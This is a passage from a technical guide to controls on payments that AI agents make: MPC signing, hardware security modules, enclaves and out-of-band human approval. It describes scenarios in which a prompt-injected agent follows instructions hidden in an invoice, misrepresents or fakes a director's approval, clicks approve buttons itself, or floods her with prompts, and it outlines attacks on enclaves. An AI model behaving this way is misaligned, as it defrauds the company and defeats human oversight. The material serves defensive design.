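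For example, let k₁ be 7, k₂ be 4 and x be 3, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 have shares 10 and 5 of k₁, as before, and shares 9 and 8 of k₂. Holder 1 computes 10 × 3 + 9 = 39 ≡ 6, and holder 3 computes 5 × 3 + 8 = 23 ≡ 1. Combining these results with the usual coefficients, 7 and 5, gives 7 × 6 + 5 × 1 = 47 ≡ 3, which matches k₁x + k₂ = 7 × 3 + 4 = 25 ≡ 3. Each holder can work alone because x is public and the calculation never multiplies two secrets.

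### What the seal protects against

With separate signatures, a thief who steals two signing keys under a 2-of-3 rule can approve any payment. In Porechna's design, the thief also needs the approvers' shares for an unused slot, because made-up shares won't match the published hashes. The approvers can refresh the shares for unused slots, as they can with key shares.

For a simple quorum, the check on the revealed shares appears to provide most of the protection. The enforcement point holds no secret and has no stored seal to compare with the new one. In effect, each approver supplies a signature and a share, which is a one-time secret fixed in advance. The share is a second obstacle only if a thief has to break into a different place to get it. Standard hardware modules can protect the signing key but not the shares, which would usually be stored on a server. If the signing key is on that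 server too, a thief who breaks into it gets both.

The protection also has a gap that Porechna acknowledges. Approvers reveal their shares for a slot when they approve something. Suppose the finance director and the purchasing manager approve a payment, but their messages never reach the enforcement point. The slot is still unused, and anyone who intercepted the messages has the shares. A thief who also holds both signing keys can use those shares to sign a different payment. An attacker who controls the message service could cause this by withholding genuine approvals. Porechna's remedy is to freeze any unused slot that already carries an approval from someone whose key has been stolen, but the company can do this only after it discovers the theft.

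The seal does not protect against approvers who are deceived or bribed. Bybit's signers were deceived into signing a malicious transaction, and they would have sealed it too. Two bribed approvers can satisfy both gates.

The design also cannot control an ordinary bank or blockchain account that accepts only standard signatures, because the seal is not a standard signature. The company's own payment service or a programmable blockchain account can check the seal. For an ordinary account, a protected machine could hold the account's key, check both gates and then produce the standard signature, but an attacker who took over that machine could sign without the approvals.

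Approving an action is quick, but the members must prepare the slots in advance. Porechna calculates that with 20 members, preparing a batch of 10,000 slots requires each member to send about 12 megabytes. At 2,000 actions a day, the batch would last five days, although she intends the design for rare, valuable operations. The design is still research, and companies cannot buy it as a product. The published demonstration uses stand-in signatures that a quantum computer could break, and she has not yet identified a specific setup protocol that meets all her conditions.

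### Checking a rule on hidden data

Porechna suggests that the seal could enforce more complex rules, such as giving some approvers more weight than others, requiring more approvers for larger payments, or keeping a running total that no individual party can see.

Suppose three servers keep the total an agent has paid today hidden by each holding a share of it. When the agent requests another payment, the servers add it to their shares without exchanging messages. They then use a joint calculation, like the one in ML-DSA, to compare the new total with the daily limit, and reveal only whether the total is within the limit. People can still learn something about the total from that result. If the servers refuse a payment of $50,000, everyone involved learns that less than $50,000 of the limit remains.

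Porechna's proofs cover the simple quorum, and each richer rule would need its own analysis. Most companies also have no reason to hide the day's total from their own payment service. Hiding the data becomes useful when the servers belong to different organizations, such as two banks that want to enforce a joint limit without showing each other their customers' payments.

### A co-signer that withholds its share

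A simpler arrangement lets the servers read the payment and check the rules openly, and uses MPC only to sign. On the blog of Nillion, a company that has demonstrated the idea, Reis and Santos describe one for trading agents. The agent can log in to a network of signing servers but holds no part of the key. The user sets limits on amounts, asset types, recipient addresses and times. When the agent requests a signature, the servers sign only if the transaction satisfies these limits.

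A server enforces a rule by withholding its part of the signature. As with FROST, each server has to check the request itself. Otherwise an attacker needs to control only the server that does the checking. With presigning, the servers complete most of the protocol before they know which payment they will sign, so each must check the rules just before it releases its final response.

Running totals are harder to enforce than limits on single payments. Suppose three servers share a key under a 2-of-3 rule, and each refuses to sign more than $100,000 a day. If each server counts only the payments it signed, a hijacked agent can send $50,000 through each of the three pairs. Each server belongs to two pairs, so it counts only $100,000, but the company has paid $150,000. The servers need a common total that they update before signing, or one server that must take part in every payment.

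The check takes a fraction of a second, so it suits agents that act thousands of times a day. It cannot detect a fraudulent invoice that satisfies every rule.

### When one vendor runs most of the parties

Companies often buy MPC signing as a service, and the vendor may run several of the servers. A 2-of-3 rule protects against one break-in only if the three parties are separate. If a vendor holds two shares, anyone who controls the vendor can sign without the company. Assuming, as in the earlier illustration, a 2% chance that an attacker controls any one party, the chance that an attacker can sign is about 0.12% with three separate parties. It is 2% if one vendor holds two of the shares, the same as with a single signer.

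| Who holds the shares | Can the vendor sign alone? | Can the company sign if the vendor is offline? | Can anyone bypass the vendor's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3: vendor two, company one | Yes | No | The vendor can |
| 2-of-3: vendor one, company two | No | Yes | Anyone with both company shares can |
| 2-of-3: vendor, second vendor and company one each | No | Yes, with the second vendor | The company and the second vendor can together |
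| 2-of-2: vendor one, company one | No | No | No |

The last layout makes the vendor's rule check unavoidable, but the company can't pay anyone during a vendor outage. If the vendor goes out of business and its share disappears, the company loses the key. A sealed backup of the vendor's share, held by a third organization, would prevent that, though whoever opened it could combine it with the company's share.

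Counting shares can also overstate the protection. A vendor that supplies and automatically updates the software on the company's own server may be able to take the share stored there as well. Splitting the key also protects less if the vendor's staff can change the payment rules for every server from one control panel. Before relying on the service, the company should find out who can update each server and who can change its rules, and test whether it can still sign or recover the key with the vendor disconnected.

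## Hardware security modules: keys that machines use without a person

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. HSMs can be cards inside servers or boxes in locked racks, and cloud providers also rent them out. A finance director's security key protects its private key similarly, but it signs only after someone touches it. An HSM normally signs for any program that logs in with the right credentials, and it can produce thousands of signatures a second.

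In the supplier-payment example, the HSM would hold the key that the company's payment service uses to sign instructions to the bank. The agent has no login for the HSM, so it submits a $500,000 payment to the payment service, which checks the director's approval and then requests a signature from the HSM.

### One signing request

AWS sells a cloud HSM under the name CloudHSM. A request to it, or to a similar product, goes through these steps.

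1. **Login.** The payment service connects to the module and logs in. In CloudHSM it does so as a "crypto user", the role that can use keys, as AWS shows in an example command.
2. **Key handle.** The service looks up the payment key by its label and receives a handle, a number that refers to the key inside the module. The key itself stays where it is.
3. **Permitted operations.** Each key has attributes that list what it may do, such as sign or decrypt. The module checks them and confirms that this user may use this key.
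4. **Signing.** The service sends the data, often only the action digest d, and the module returns σ = Sign(sk, d).
5. **Log entry.** The module may record the event.

The login in step 1 needs a password, and no person is there to type it, so the company has to store it where the payment service can read it. The AWS Security Blog suggests an encrypted password store. Any program that can read the stored password can log in as the payment service.

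Step 5 varies between products. AWS's *How HSM audit logging works* says that nobody can switch off audit logging in CloudHSM, and that every event has a time stamp and a sequence number, so a gap in the numbers points to tampering. Each module in a group keeps its own log, so an auditor has to combine them. By contrast, Entrust's *Audit Logging* says that nShield modules do not record signatures by default. Thales' *Audit Log Categories and HSM Events* lists signing among the events that Luna modules can log.

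A company should make a test signature and look for it in the log before relying on the product. Even a complete log is unlikely to contain the supplier's name if the module received only a digest. The payment service therefore needs its own record that links each digest to a payment.

### Speed, price and spare modules

AWS publishes approximate signing rates for groups of modules, which it calls clusters. The current type of module is hsm2m.medium.

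| Signature type | Two modules | Three modules | Six modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on the P-256 curve | 3,000 a second | 4,500 a second | 7,000 a second |
| RSA with a 2,048-bit key | 2,000 a second | 3,000 a second | 5,000 a second |

At 3,000 signatures a second, signing an agent's 2,000 daily actions would take less than a second in total. AWS measured these rates with one program running on one server, and recommends that customers test their own workload. An overloaded cluster returns errors, so the payment service must be able to wait and retry. Other products are slower. Microsoft lists 330 P-256 signatures a second for its cloud service, which is still far more than an agent that pays invoices would need.

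Logging in to an HSM can take longer than signing with it. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m medium Instance Type* describes slow logins when many clients connected at once. AWS released a fix in December 2025, but customers with older clusters had to reset their users' passwords to benefit from it. Programs can avoid the delay by logging in once and keeping the session open, but an intruder on the program's server could then use that session to sign without knowing the password.

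AWS charges by the hour for each module, at a rate that depends on the region. At an illustrative $1.50 an hour, two modules would cost 2 × 1.50 × 8,760 = $26,280 a year, regardless of how many actions the agent takes. At 2,000 actions a day, that is about 3.6 cents per action.

AWS advises at least two modules in separate locations for production use, and three if newly created keys must survive a failure. Unlike security keys, modules in a cluster hold copies of the same keys, so the company can keep paying suppliers if it loses one module.

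### Using a key without extracting it

A non-extractable key is one that the module will not output under any command. This prevents theft of the key but does not limit who can obtain signatures from it. Algithami notes that on a blockchain, anyone who can obtain signatures controls the assets as directly as someone who holds the key.

Suppose the company skips the separate payment service and gives the agent's own server a login to the HSM. An attacker hides instructions in an invoice, the agent follows them, and the server sends the module a request to sign a payment to the attacker's account. Because the login is genuine and the key's attributes permit signing, the module returns a valid signature and the bank makes the payment.

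Because the key stays inside the HSM, a company that discovers an attack can stop new signatures by cancelling the login the attacker used. An attacker who had stolen the key could keep signing until the bank accepted a new public key. But the attacker can still use signatures collected before the login was cancelled. At 3,000 signatures a second, one minute of access yields 180,000 signed payments. An expiry time in each payment record limits how long these can be used, provided the bank or blockchain enforces it.

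A claim that a key is "non-extractable" also needs checking. Some keys have an attribute that lets the module encrypt them with another key and output the result. This is called wrapping, and it is usually done for backup or transfer. An attacker who can choose a wrapping key they know can decrypt the copy outside the module. A payment key should not permit wrapping unless the company has a tested reason for it, and the login that signs payments should not be able to change the key's attributes.

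### DigiNotar, 2011

An intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, obtained hundreds of false signatures from keys held in network-connected HSMs in a highly secured room. A certificate authority is a business that signs digital certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. Browsers around the world trusted DigiNotar's signatures.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation. The intruder entered on 17 June 2011 through web servers running outdated software. By 1 July they had tunneled through other machines to the certificate servers' network, and they eventually compromised all eight servers. After several failed attempts, they issued the first false certificate on 10 July, in Google's name. That evening one server issued 198 more in four hours.

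The investigators identified 531 false certificates, including ones for Skype, Facebook and the CIA, and could not rule out others. Someone used a false Google certificate to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

At DigiNotar, an intruder who controlled a certificate server still needed an active key in the HSM to issue a certificate. Staff activated keys by inserting a smartcard, but several keys were always active because the servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals. Those keys could also sign the intruder's certificates. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had inserted or removed the cards.

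The investigation did not find that the intruder extracted any key, and the intruder did not need to. Files with suspicious dates suggest that the intruder also tried to use the HSM directly, without the certificate software, but the investigators did not settle that question. The HSMs' own logs were no help because the modules deleted them whenever someone turned the power off. The manufacturer recommended sending the logs to a separate server, but DigiNotar did not do so.

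The intruder also compromised the server of an authority used for retail payments. According to DigiNotar, that authority's smartcard stayed in a vault throughout, and the server's logs showed no activity. Hoogstraaten and colleagues accepted it as the only authority that could not have issued false certificates. This conclusion rests partly on DigiNotar's word, but it fits the way the HSMs worked, because an inactive key can't sign even if an intruder controls the server.

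DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with its back-office records. A company with a payment agent can run the same comparison every few minutes, matching the HSM's signatures against approved payments. It should keep the approval records on a machine the payment service can't alter, because DigiNotar's intruder deleted records on the certificate servers. The remaining records were unreliable, so nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, and software makers had to stop trusting nearly all of them.

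### Narrowing what a caller can sign

**Separate keys.** DigiNotar's certificate keys had to stay active because they also signed the revocation lists. In principle, a separate key could have signed the lists, although not all software accepts that arrangement. A company with an agent can use one key for routine invoices, another for large payments and a third for software releases, each with its own login, so that an attacker who takes over the release service can't pay anyone. Thales also lists events for per-key authorization, which lets a company require a further secret before a program can use a particular key.

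Some modules can limit how many times a key signs. If a company pays about 40 suppliers a day, a daily limit of 50 signatures would stop an attacker from collecting 180,000 in a minute. It would not stop a single fraudulent payment of $500,000, because the module counts signatures and has no access to payment amounts.

An administrator who can reset the payment service's password can log in as the payment service. According to AWS, CloudHSM can require several administrators (a quorum) to approve password changes, new users, and changes to the quorum rule itself. This does not stop an attacker who already controls the payment service and uses its existing login.

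**A quorum for each use of a key.** CloudHSM can also require several users to approve signing with a particular key, wrapping it, sharing it or changing its attributes. The company sets the number when it creates or imports the key. AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI* explains that at least that many users, including the owner, must have access to the key. For a quorum of two, the owner must share it with one other user.

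CloudHSM approvers use their own keys, outside the module, to sign a token, which is a small file the module issues. Whether this protects a payment depends on what the token contains. AWS gives an example from an older CloudHSM tool, for administrators' operations only, in which the token contains an identifier, a type of operation, a key handle and the requesting user. A signing token with only those fields would permit use of the key without specifying what the key signs. A hijacked payment service could then collect approvals for a payment to the genuine supplier and use them for a different payment. The company should test for this by getting approval for one digest and submitting another.

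The Swiss manufacturer Securosys offers finer rules. A key's policy can name several groups of approvers, each with its own quorum, and every group must reach its quorum before the module signs. With one group for finance and another for purchasing, two finance directors can't approve a payment alone. A time lock can delay the signature to give others a chance to object, and a timeout makes the approval expire. A timeout of zero means the approval never expires, so a careless setting could leave an unused approval valid for years.

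Some HSMs can run a customer's own rule-checking code inside the tamper-resistant boundary. The payment service then sends the full payment record m instead of its digest. The code checks that the supplier's account is on an approved list and, if the amount is above the limit, verifies the director's signature. If the checks pass, it computes the digest itself, as the enforcement point does, and uses the key.

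The controls differ mainly in how much information about the action reaches the module.

| Control | What the module checks | What an attacker in the payment service can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | Caller and key | Sign anything with that service's keys |
| Usage limit | Number of signatures | Sign any payment until the limit |
| Administrator quorum | Administrators' commands | Sign anything with the existing login |
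| Key-use quorum | Approvals, and the digest if the token includes it | Deceive the approvers, or reuse approvals that have no digest |
| Rule-checking code | The fields of the payment | Make payments that satisfy the rules |

Only the last control depends on what the action means. It also adds risks, because a mistake in the program can wrongly release signatures and every change to the rules requires changing code inside the module. The company should require a quorum for updates and make sure that no other login can use the key without going through the program.

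Requiring a quorum of people to approve each use of a key brings back the delay of human approval. Code that checks payments against rules can instead handle 2,000 routine payments a day and require the director's signature only on the large ones.

### What FIPS 140-3 validation covers

HSM sellers usually advertise a certificate for FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The standard takes its security requirements and testing methods from the international standards ISO/IEC 19790 and ISO/IEC 24759, according to the Federal Register (2019). Independent laboratories test the modules, and a validation program run by the US and Canadian governments issues the certificates.

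FIPS validation tests, among other things, whether a hardware security module computes approved algorithms correctly, checks itself for faults, authenticates its users, and protects and erases keys properly. At Level 3 of the four levels, the module must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its case, and it must identify individual users instead of just their roles. AWS (2024) offers hsm2m.medium, which supports Level 3, but also lets customers set up clusters outside FIPS mode, so a company that needs validation has to choose a cluster in FIPS mode.

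A certificate applies to particular versions of a module. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a page by a seller of certificate-management software, advises checking that the certificate matches the exact software or firmware version in use, not just the product family. After an update, a module can therefore be secure but no longer match its certificate.

Testing covers only the module. It doesn't establish whether the agent can read the payment service's password, whether a supplier's invoice is genuine, or whether the company uses one key for too many purposes. It also wouldn't have prevented the false certificates at DigiNotar, because the requests came from servers that were entitled to make them.

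Many modules in service have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date for moving all of these certificates to a historical list. The move doesn't disable a module or mean that someone has broken it. NIST still supports buying and using such modules for existing systems, and lets federal agencies decide when to accept only FIPS 140-3. It also warned that the choice of FIPS 140-3 products might remain limited for several years. A private company can keep using its older HSM unless a customer or regulator requires an active certificate, but for a new system it makes sense to buy one validated under the current standard.

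### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Rule-checking code can also run in a secure enclave, shielded from the rest of the machine. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Enclaves run on ordinary servers, so they are easier to program than an HSM and have much more computing power.

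A company that rents a server needs evidence that its own program is running in the enclave before it sends the payment key there. Remote attestation provides this evidence.

1. The company builds the rule-checking program and computes its measurement, M, a hash of the code and its initial settings.
2. The server loads the program into an enclave, and the processor computes the measurement of what it loaded.
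3. The program creates a key pair inside the enclave for receiving secrets.
4. The company sends a fresh random number.
5. The processor produces a report with the measurement, its security version, the random number and a hash of the enclave's public key. It signs the report with an attestation key, whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.
6. The company checks the signature and the certificates, and confirms that the measurement equals M, the random number is the one it sent, and the processor has current security updates.
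7. It encrypts the payment key with the enclave's public key and sends it.

The random number prevents someone from replaying an old report. The hash of the public key ensures that only the measured program can decrypt the payment key. The company must also reject reports from enclaves in debug mode, because that mode lets the server's operator read the enclave's memory.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program's rules are sensible or free of mistakes. If the code fails to check the supplier's account number, every enclave that runs it will have the same fault and still produce a valid attestation report.

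Running totals need particular care because an attacker who controls the server can reset them by restoring old data. An enclave usually stores its data on the server's disk, encrypted so that the operator can't read it. Suppose the program in the enclave has paid out $90,000 of a $100,000 daily limit. The attacker can restart the enclave with that morning's encrypted file, which records a total of zero. The file is genuine, so the program accepts it and allows another $100,000. To prevent this, the company has to keep a counter somewhere the attacker can't reset it, such as an HSM or a separate database.

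### Physical attacks on enclaves

Three attacks published in October 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply. They exploit the processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

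WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded a server's encrypted DDR4 memory traffic while Intel's SGX software was using its attestation key. The researchers worked out the key by matching repeated encrypted values to known data. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses on a running server with an interposer that cost about $50, and it worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP. TEE.fail extended the recording method to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

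An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report for a program that isn't running in an enclave. The report contains the expected measurement M and the attacker's public key. Every check in step 6 passes, and in step 7 the company sends its payment key to the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to open the company's own server, because a key taken from any other genuine machine may work. A company can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from specific processors that it knows are in a guarded building.

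Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and Intel advised customers to run the products in physically secure places. That answer is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider's buildings and staff, but it is little help to one that chose an enclave to avoid trusting the operator.

The StackWarp attack works without an interposer. It lets someone who controls a server's software interfere with a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. Researchers at the CISPA research center in Germany published it in January 2026. AMD treated it as a flaw and issued updates, so the company should check the processor's security version during attestation.

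An HSM validated at Level 3 must react when someone opens it, whereas enclaves on ordinary servers rely on memory modules that anyone with access to the machine can remove. When the two are used together, the enclave checks the payment rules, and the HSM keeps the key and accepts signing requests only from a login that the company has released to the attested program. An attacker who breaks the enclave can obtain signatures until the company cancels the login, but does not get the key. A $500,000 payment could be signed before then, unless the HSM also requires the director's approval of the payment's exact digest.

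## Out-of-band approval: asking a person on a separate channel

If a payment service requires the finance director's approval, the simplest way to ask for it is in the agent's chat window, but anyone who controls the agent's output can change the question. A hijacked agent can ask her to approve a $5,000 software renewal, submit a $500,000 payment to an attacker, and pass on her "yes" as approval for that payment. It can also invent the "yes", because the payment service receives her reply only through the agent.

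Some agent products draw an approval box with ordinary code outside the language model, so the model can't rewrite the amount shown in it. This is safer than asking for approval in a chat message, but the box is still on the agent's computer, and an agent that can run commands or move the mouse there may be able to click the approve button itself.

An approval request in a chat window also works only if someone is watching the chat. WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026) explains that waiting for a click in the same browser session works for simple chatbots but fails for agents that run in the background or on a schedule.

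Out-of-band approval means requesting and receiving a person's consent over a channel and device separate from those used to request the action. The separate device stops malware on the agent's machine from answering, and the separate channel, which runs from the enforcement point to the approver, stops the agent from editing the question or the reply. Neither helps if the message repeats the agent's summary, so the enforcement point must supply the details from its own record.

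### CIBA, step by step

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an open standard for getting a person's approval on their phone for a request that started elsewhere. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) was written for people, such as a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer at the counter, but software companies now use the standard for agents.

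The client is the program that needs the approval. The provider is the login service that can identify the user and reach her phone. If she approves, the provider issues an access token, a string a program presents to show it has permission.

1. **Request.** The client proves its own identity and sends a request straight to the provider, without going through a browser. It identifies the user by one hint, such as an email address. It can add a short text called a binding message and ask for a particular expiry time.
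2. **Acknowledgment.** The provider replies at once with a long random request number and the number of seconds until the request expires.
3. **Notification.** The provider chooses a way to reach the user, typically through her phone.
4. **Decision.** The user authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses.
5. **Delivery.** The client receives the token, or an error that distinguishes a refusal from an expired request.

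The client receives the result in one of three ways, which it chooses when it registers with the provider.

| Mode | How the result arrives | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | The client asks the provider repeatedly, by default at least five seconds apart | Needs no incoming connection, but a four-hour wait could take 2,880 requests |
| Ping | The provider sends a notice, and the client then collects the token | Few messages, and the client must prove its identity to collect |
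| Push | The provider sends the token itself | Fewest messages, but the client must protect the receiving address and check that the token is genuine |

Ping suits a payment that may wait for hours, because a stolen notice contains no token.

### Who writes the question

The binding message is meant to appear on both devices, so the user can see that the prompt on her phone belongs to the request on the other screen. Fernandez and colleagues give the example code "W4SCT". The message is optional in the basic standard, but the Australian identity scheme ConnectID (2026) requires one that states the purpose of the request in readable words.

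The client supplies the binding message, so it matters which program acts as the client. In the sample code from Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, the agent's application fills in a template with details of the proposed action. The template limits what the language model can write, but an attacker who controls the application can send any text.

Auth0, which sells login services, claims that even a compromised agent can't carry out sensitive actions without a person's approval. In its example of a stock purchase, the login provider reports the person's decision to the agent, which then makes the trade. The claim therefore holds only if the trading service requires the approval token and the agent has no other way to log in to it.

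The link between the two devices is weak even without an agent. Duende Software's *Best current Practices for Cross-Device Flows* (2022) notes that nothing authenticates the channel between the device that starts a request and the one that approves it, so security depends on the user's judgment. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, 2026), published by the IETF in August 2026, describes attacks that exploit this weakness and how to reduce them. An agent makes the user's judgment harder, because the director may have no first screen to compare with her phone.

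A company can avoid both problems by making the enforcement point the provider's client. The agent submits the payment but has no account with the provider, so it can't write the question or collect the token.

### Putting the amount and payee in the request

An ordinary access token has a scope, a broad label such as "payments", which could permit any payment until the token expires. Rich Authorization Requests add a structured description of the exact permission. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) uses a bank transfer as its main example and lists CIBA among the places where the description can go. The description of the $500,000 payment would have the following fields.

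| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| type | payment_initiation |
| locations | Address of the company's payment service |
| instructedAmount | 500000.00 USD |
| creditorName | Supplier's name |
| creditorAccount | Account ending 4417 |
| remittanceInformationUnstructured | Invoice number |

The company can define further fields, such as the action digest. The provider must reject a request with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. It must also give the approved details to the service that will enforce them.

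The payment then goes through these steps.

1. The agent submits the payment. The payment service creates its record and holds the payment.
2. The payment service sends the provider a signed CIBA request with the fields above, the director's identifier and an expiry of four hours.
3. The provider checks the signature and the fields, and notifies the director's phone.
4. The app on her phone displays the amount, payee, account and invoice number. She compares them with the invoice and approves.
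5. The provider notifies the payment service, which collects the token.
6. The payment service checks that the provider issued the token and that its details match the stored record. It marks the payment's one-time number as used and pays.

The payment service has to enforce single use itself. CIBA lets a client collect a token only once per request, but the token may remain valid afterward. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, the token lasts an hour, so a service that doesn't check for reuse could pay the same invoice several times. They also let each company decide how the details appear on the approver's screen, so a company should send a test payment and check that the full account number appears on the phone.

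The token is the provider's statement that the director approved the payment, not her own signature, so an attacker who controls the provider can issue a token for a payment she never saw. An attacker who controls only the agent can request a fraudulent payment but can't approve it or change how the phone describes it.

### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico arrangement

In March 2026, IBM described a product arrangement with Auth0 and Yubico that follows this pattern. IBM's agents propose actions, and a "consent engine" compares each one with the company's policy. Routine actions proceed automatically. For a high-risk action, Auth0's service sends a CIBA request to the responsible person, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the most serious actions, that person must also tap a YubiKey.

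IBM says the tap provides non-repudiation, meaning clear proof that a specific, verified person authorized the action. IBM also calls the tap cryptographic proof of presence, which is a weaker claim unless the key signs the payment's details. The example text has no account number, so it would read the same if a fraudster had replaced Vendor X's account with their own.

A company could add a hardware key at either of two points. The provider can require the key when the director authenticates in step 4. A CIBA client can request a particular strength of authentication, but the provider decides which method to use, so the payment service should check the authentication level that the provider reports. With this design, an attacker who controls the provider still doesn't need the key.

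The stronger option is for the payment service to collect a hardware signature on the action digest and verify it with a public key it has stored itself. An attacker who controls the provider could then issue a token but couldn't produce the signature. The director would still get a notice on her phone.

According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, a gateway from the security company Hypr keeps the credentials for a company's tools and gives agents only short-lived tokens. A supervisor approves sensitive actions with a passkey. For coding agents on workstations, Hypr can currently route and block traffic on macOS, but its Windows 11 support mainly reports what agents do. A Windows agent that can reach a tool without going through the gateway could therefore act without approval.

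In a system from the identity company Proof, the agent itself presents the action to the user. A hardware-protected key then signs the terms the user approved, and the receiving service checks them. The agent can't change the terms after the signature, but it may be able to influence how they appear on screen beforehand.

### What an attacker needs for each channel

A company can reach its finance director by email, text message, phone call or an app. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guideline SP 800-63B-4 finalized in July 2025, sets rules for these channels. The rules cover logins, not payment approvals, but many of the attacks are the same.

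| Channel | What an attacker needs | NIST's rule for logins |
|---|---|---|
| Email with a link or code | Access to her mailbox | Prohibited |
| Text message with a code | Her phone number, or a trick that gets her to disclose the code | Restricted |
| Phone call | Her phone number and a convincing voice, or a convincing lie | Restricted for delivering codes, and recognition by voice is prohibited |
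| Push notice with an "approve" button | One careless tap | Not acceptable, even with codes to compare |
| Push notice with number matching | A way to get the number to her | Acceptable with at least six digits |
| Passkey | Her device and its PIN or her biometric, or a false display | Acceptable, and resistant to phishing |

"Restricted" means an organization may use the telephone network only if it accepts the risk, tells users about the risk, offers them another method and plans for NIST no longer permitting the network's use. The main risk is that an attacker can take over a phone number without touching the phone. In SIM swapping, for example, the attacker persuades the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. NIST recommends checking for recent SIM changes before sending a code.

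A push notification goes to an app that the company has enrolled, so a stolen phone number isn't enough to receive it. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* nevertheless says that attackers routinely intercept push approvals through social engineering or SIM swapping. Social engineering (deceiving the user) is a direct threat, but SIM swapping matters mainly if the company lets someone enroll a new phone with a code sent by text message. The article is an opinion piece by a product manager at Yubico, which sells the hardware keys the article recommends.

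A passkey is a WebAuthn credential stored on a phone, computer or security key. Its response is tied to the real site's domain, so a fake approval page can't use it. But if a person types a code into a fake page, the attacker can enter it on the real one before it expires. For this reason, NIST doesn't count any method with manual entry as phishing-resistant.

Face recognition needs an extra step in any of these apps. A phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while she reads the news, so NIST requires an explicit action, such as a tap, to show that she meant to respond.

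### Repeated prompts

An attacker can keep sending prompts until the approver accepts one, either by mistake or to stop the prompts. This happened at Uber in September 2022. An attacker who had a contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent a prompt to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

Suppose an approver has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each fraudulent prompt. After 50 prompts, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Limiting prompts to three lowers it to about 3%. The 1% is illustrative, and real people may become more suspicious or more tired after many prompts.

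The attacker at Uber needed a password to trigger the prompts, but a hijacked agent can trigger them without one because it already submits requests as part of its normal work. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked may resubmit a refused payment if its software treats the refusal as a temporary error.

NIST recommends limiting how many push notifications a service sends after a person's last successful login. The payment service can similarly limit an agent to one pending request per invoice. After a refusal, it can block further payments for that invoice until a person reopens it. The block should also cover new payments to the same account, or the agent could change the invoice number and ask again.

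CIBA has an optional defense called a user code, a secret that the user must give the client before the provider will send a prompt. This works at a shop counter, but an agent that runs overnight would have to interrupt the director for the code. If the agent stored the code, which the standard forbids, a hijacked agent could send as many prompts as it could without the defense.

Number matching makes users less likely to approve a login by mistake. The computer displays a number at login, and the user types it into her phone. If an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so she can't approve it by just tapping a button. A random guess has a one in a million chance of matching a six-digit number, but some apps use only two digits, which raises the chance to one in 100. Letting the user pick the number from a short list is worse, and NIST doesn't accept it.

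NIST publishes no measurement of how many wrong approvals number matching prevents. An attacker can also try to get around number matching by calling the user, claiming to be from the IT department and reading out the number.

When an agent makes a payment, where the number appears matters more than how long it is. If the agent displays the number in its chat window, a hijacked agent can show the number for a fraudulent payment next to a description of a genuine one. The number should appear only on the payment service's page, beside the amount and account. The director then has to open that page to approve the payment, although she can still copy the number without reading the rest.

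### Phone calls and cloned voices

A phone call lets the director ask why the supplier changed its bank account or why the payment is urgent, which she can't do with a push notification. But it takes several minutes of two people's time, so it suits a few payments a week.

A familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking, because software can imitate a person's voice from recordings. An attacker might call the payments clerk in the director's voice and approve the $500,000 payment. The usual defense is a call-back, where the clerk hangs up and dials the director's number from the company directory. The attacker then has to control that number as well as imitate the voice. Calling a number given in the request or by the caller provides no protection, because the attacker could have supplied it.

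SIM swapping or call forwarding can send even a proper call-back to the attacker, so the clerk needs evidence that doesn't depend on the voice. For example, the payment service could send a six-digit code for this payment to the director's enrolled app, and she could read it to the clerk after they discuss the amount and account. Even the director's real voice isn't enough if someone has deceived her.

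The same caution applies to the software that places the call. If the agent dials, it can choose the number, play a cloned voice to the clerk and write the record of the conversation. A person or the enforcement point should start the call and record its result.

### What the agent does while it waits

A person may take minutes or hours to answer, so the agent should not stop all its work to wait for one approval. Auth0 recommends asynchronous approval, in which the agent sends the request and continues with other tasks. In Auth0's example, the software saves the agent's place, checks for an answer on a schedule, and resumes at a different step depending on whether the user approved or refused.

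The agent must not take steps that assume the request will be approved. If it emails the supplier that $500,000 is on its way and the approver then refuses, the supplier will be expecting money that isn't coming. The payment service should keep the pending request in its own database, so that restarting the agent doesn't lose the approval or send a second request.

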